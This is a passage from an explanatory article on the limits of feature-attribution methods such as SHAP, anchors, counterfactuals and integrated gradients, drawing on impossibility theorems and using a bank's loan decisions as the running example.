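where $|_S$ restricts the functions to the sample. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a combination of predictions that was possible before.

An explanation must do more than exclude some functions. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where the tree splits, so its slope is zero at almost every case. Learning that the slope is zero at a person's case excludes only trees that split exactly there, and the remaining trees can still make the same predictions as the excluded ones for any finite sample of other cases.

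| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the case | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP with the marginal rule | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | The model is a decision tree of any depth |
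| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score can't change too fast and the counterfactual's score is known |
| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | – | The model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that it would have accepted them with debts of £6,000. If the bank's model could be any continuous function, the bank might still refuse someone with debts of £5,999. A guarantee that the bank refuses every case nearer to the applicant's own would help. But Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for counterfactuals by rules of thumb and can't give this guarantee.

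The bank could instead reveal that the counterfactual scores 33, which is 2 points above the pass mark, and guarantee that a £1,000 change in debt never changes a score by more than 2 points. The applicant could then be sure that any debt between £5,000 and £7,000 would be low enough to pass, if nothing else changed.

SHAP fails for deep trees because its values depend only on the average prediction and on cases that share at least one feature value with the person's own. A deep enough tree can make any predictions for a finite sample of other cases without changing these values. An anchor with 95% precision fails because it doesn't show where the exceptions are. Günther and colleagues prove that these negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so adding more doesn't help.

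These results are about what a person can exclude with certainty. Someone who thinks wildly irregular models are improbable can still reasonably learn something from a SHAP value, and Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. The positive results are also weak. SHAP counts as informative for trees of depth 20, but such a tree can have about a million different outputs, and the proof needs a sample of about a million cases to show that SHAP is informative. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

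### Why attributions can fail to answer "what if?"

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a similar limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for attributions that are complete (another name for satisfying the efficiency axiom) and linear. Linear attributions treat each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes on the way from a comparison case to the actual one.

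Suppose somebody wants to use a feature's attribution to decide whether raising the feature would raise the model's output. Specificity is how often they correctly keep their starting hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how often they correctly reject it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is that if the model could be any sufficiently flexible function, every decision rule satisfies

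$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

An attribution that satisfies completeness does not determine how the score would change if a feature changed slightly. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, a refused applicant scores 21 and the average score is 38. Completeness then requires income to have an attribution of −17, whether an extra £1,000 would raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it the same. With more features, a flexible model can still have any attribution together with any behaviour close to the applicant, because the attribution also depends on the model's scores for people very different from the applicant.

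The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

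People do draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. That inference isn't valid in general, but the theorem doesn't show that the Shapley values were wrong. The −17 is a correct comparison with the average, and the mistake is to treat it as the effect of a small change.

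### What the theorems leave possible

One reply is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a feature that can change by up to $\delta$, and a model whose output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change. If the model is sensitive enough for its output to change by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, $n$ random queries will detect this with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

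The formula works because a function whose slope is at most $L$ needs a width of at least $2\varepsilon/L$ to rise by $\varepsilon$ and fall back. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries have a 92% chance of success. But the number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

A narrower question takes fewer queries. The bank can find out with one query whether debts of £7,000 would have been low enough. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues needed only 20 queries per feature to establish the right answer, while their SHAP estimates for tabular data used 100 comparison cases and 500 subsets of features. Someone with a specific question and access to the model therefore has little reason to use attributions as a shortcut. Attributions are more useful for suggesting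 which questions to ask.

Restricting the model helps a person without access to it, who needs one answer to cover more than one case. If the bank builds its model so that lower debts can never reduce the score, one successful query at £7,000 also covers every smaller debt. This would rule out models like the one that approved an applicant using 66% of their available credit but not 55%. The restriction could reduce accuracy if the true relationship both rises and falls, as $x^3 - x$ does. For loans, it seems worth the possible loss of accuracy, since it would be hard to justify refusing someone because they owe less.

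### Errors that more queries can't reduce

Querying a model can't show how it would have differed with other training data. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists the fitted model as a source of variation in attributions, alongside the random draws. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) therefore compares its intervals with the variation from retraining on resampled data. This variation matters to a scientist who wants to know which features are important in general, but not to the refused applicant, because the bank used only one model.

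*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose blood pressure and weight are almost interchangeable, and one training run produces a model that relies on blood pressure while another produces one that relies on weight. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change between runs, so a stable ranking will be wrong about one of the models unless it is incomplete and leaves the two features unranked. Leaving them unranked seems the most honest choice for the scientist.

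In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) try to explain the population instead of a particular model. They replace the fitted model with the true average outcome for people with given features, $\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Because $\mu_0$ is unknown, estimates of its attributions have a margin of error that depends on the amount of data. Substituting a fitted model for $\mu_0$ biases these estimates, so Whitehouse et al. derive a correction that produces valid confidence intervals for a feature's average importance. Such intervals are still rare. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two existing software packages for conditional importance do not provide intervals with established coverage.

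Even perfect knowledge of $\mu_0$ wouldn't reveal what causes what, since a fever predicts an infection without causing it.

The same problem arises when the bank's refused applicant asks how much more they need to earn. If each extra pound of income adds $s$ pounds to their savings, the answer is $10/(1 + 3s)$ thousand pounds. The bank can confirm the 10, the 1 and the 3 by querying its formula, but it can't find $s$ that way.

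| What the bank knows | Extra income the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| Only its formula, and that $s$ is between 0 and 0.4 | £4,545 to £10,000 |
| Also that people who earn £1,000 more have £180 to £220 more in savings, because they earn more | £6,020 to £6,490 |
| The same difference in savings, but because education raises both income and savings | £10,000 |

A larger survey would narrow the range in the second row, but it wouldn't show which of the second and third rows is true. If the third is true, the bank will have given the applicant a precise but wrong answer.

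The bank could also put the causal claim to a severe test by looking at people whose pay rose for reasons unrelated to their education or thrift, such as a higher minimum wage. If extra income increases savings, their savings should rise by about £200 for every extra £1,000 of income. If education explains the whole difference, their savings shouldn't rise at all.
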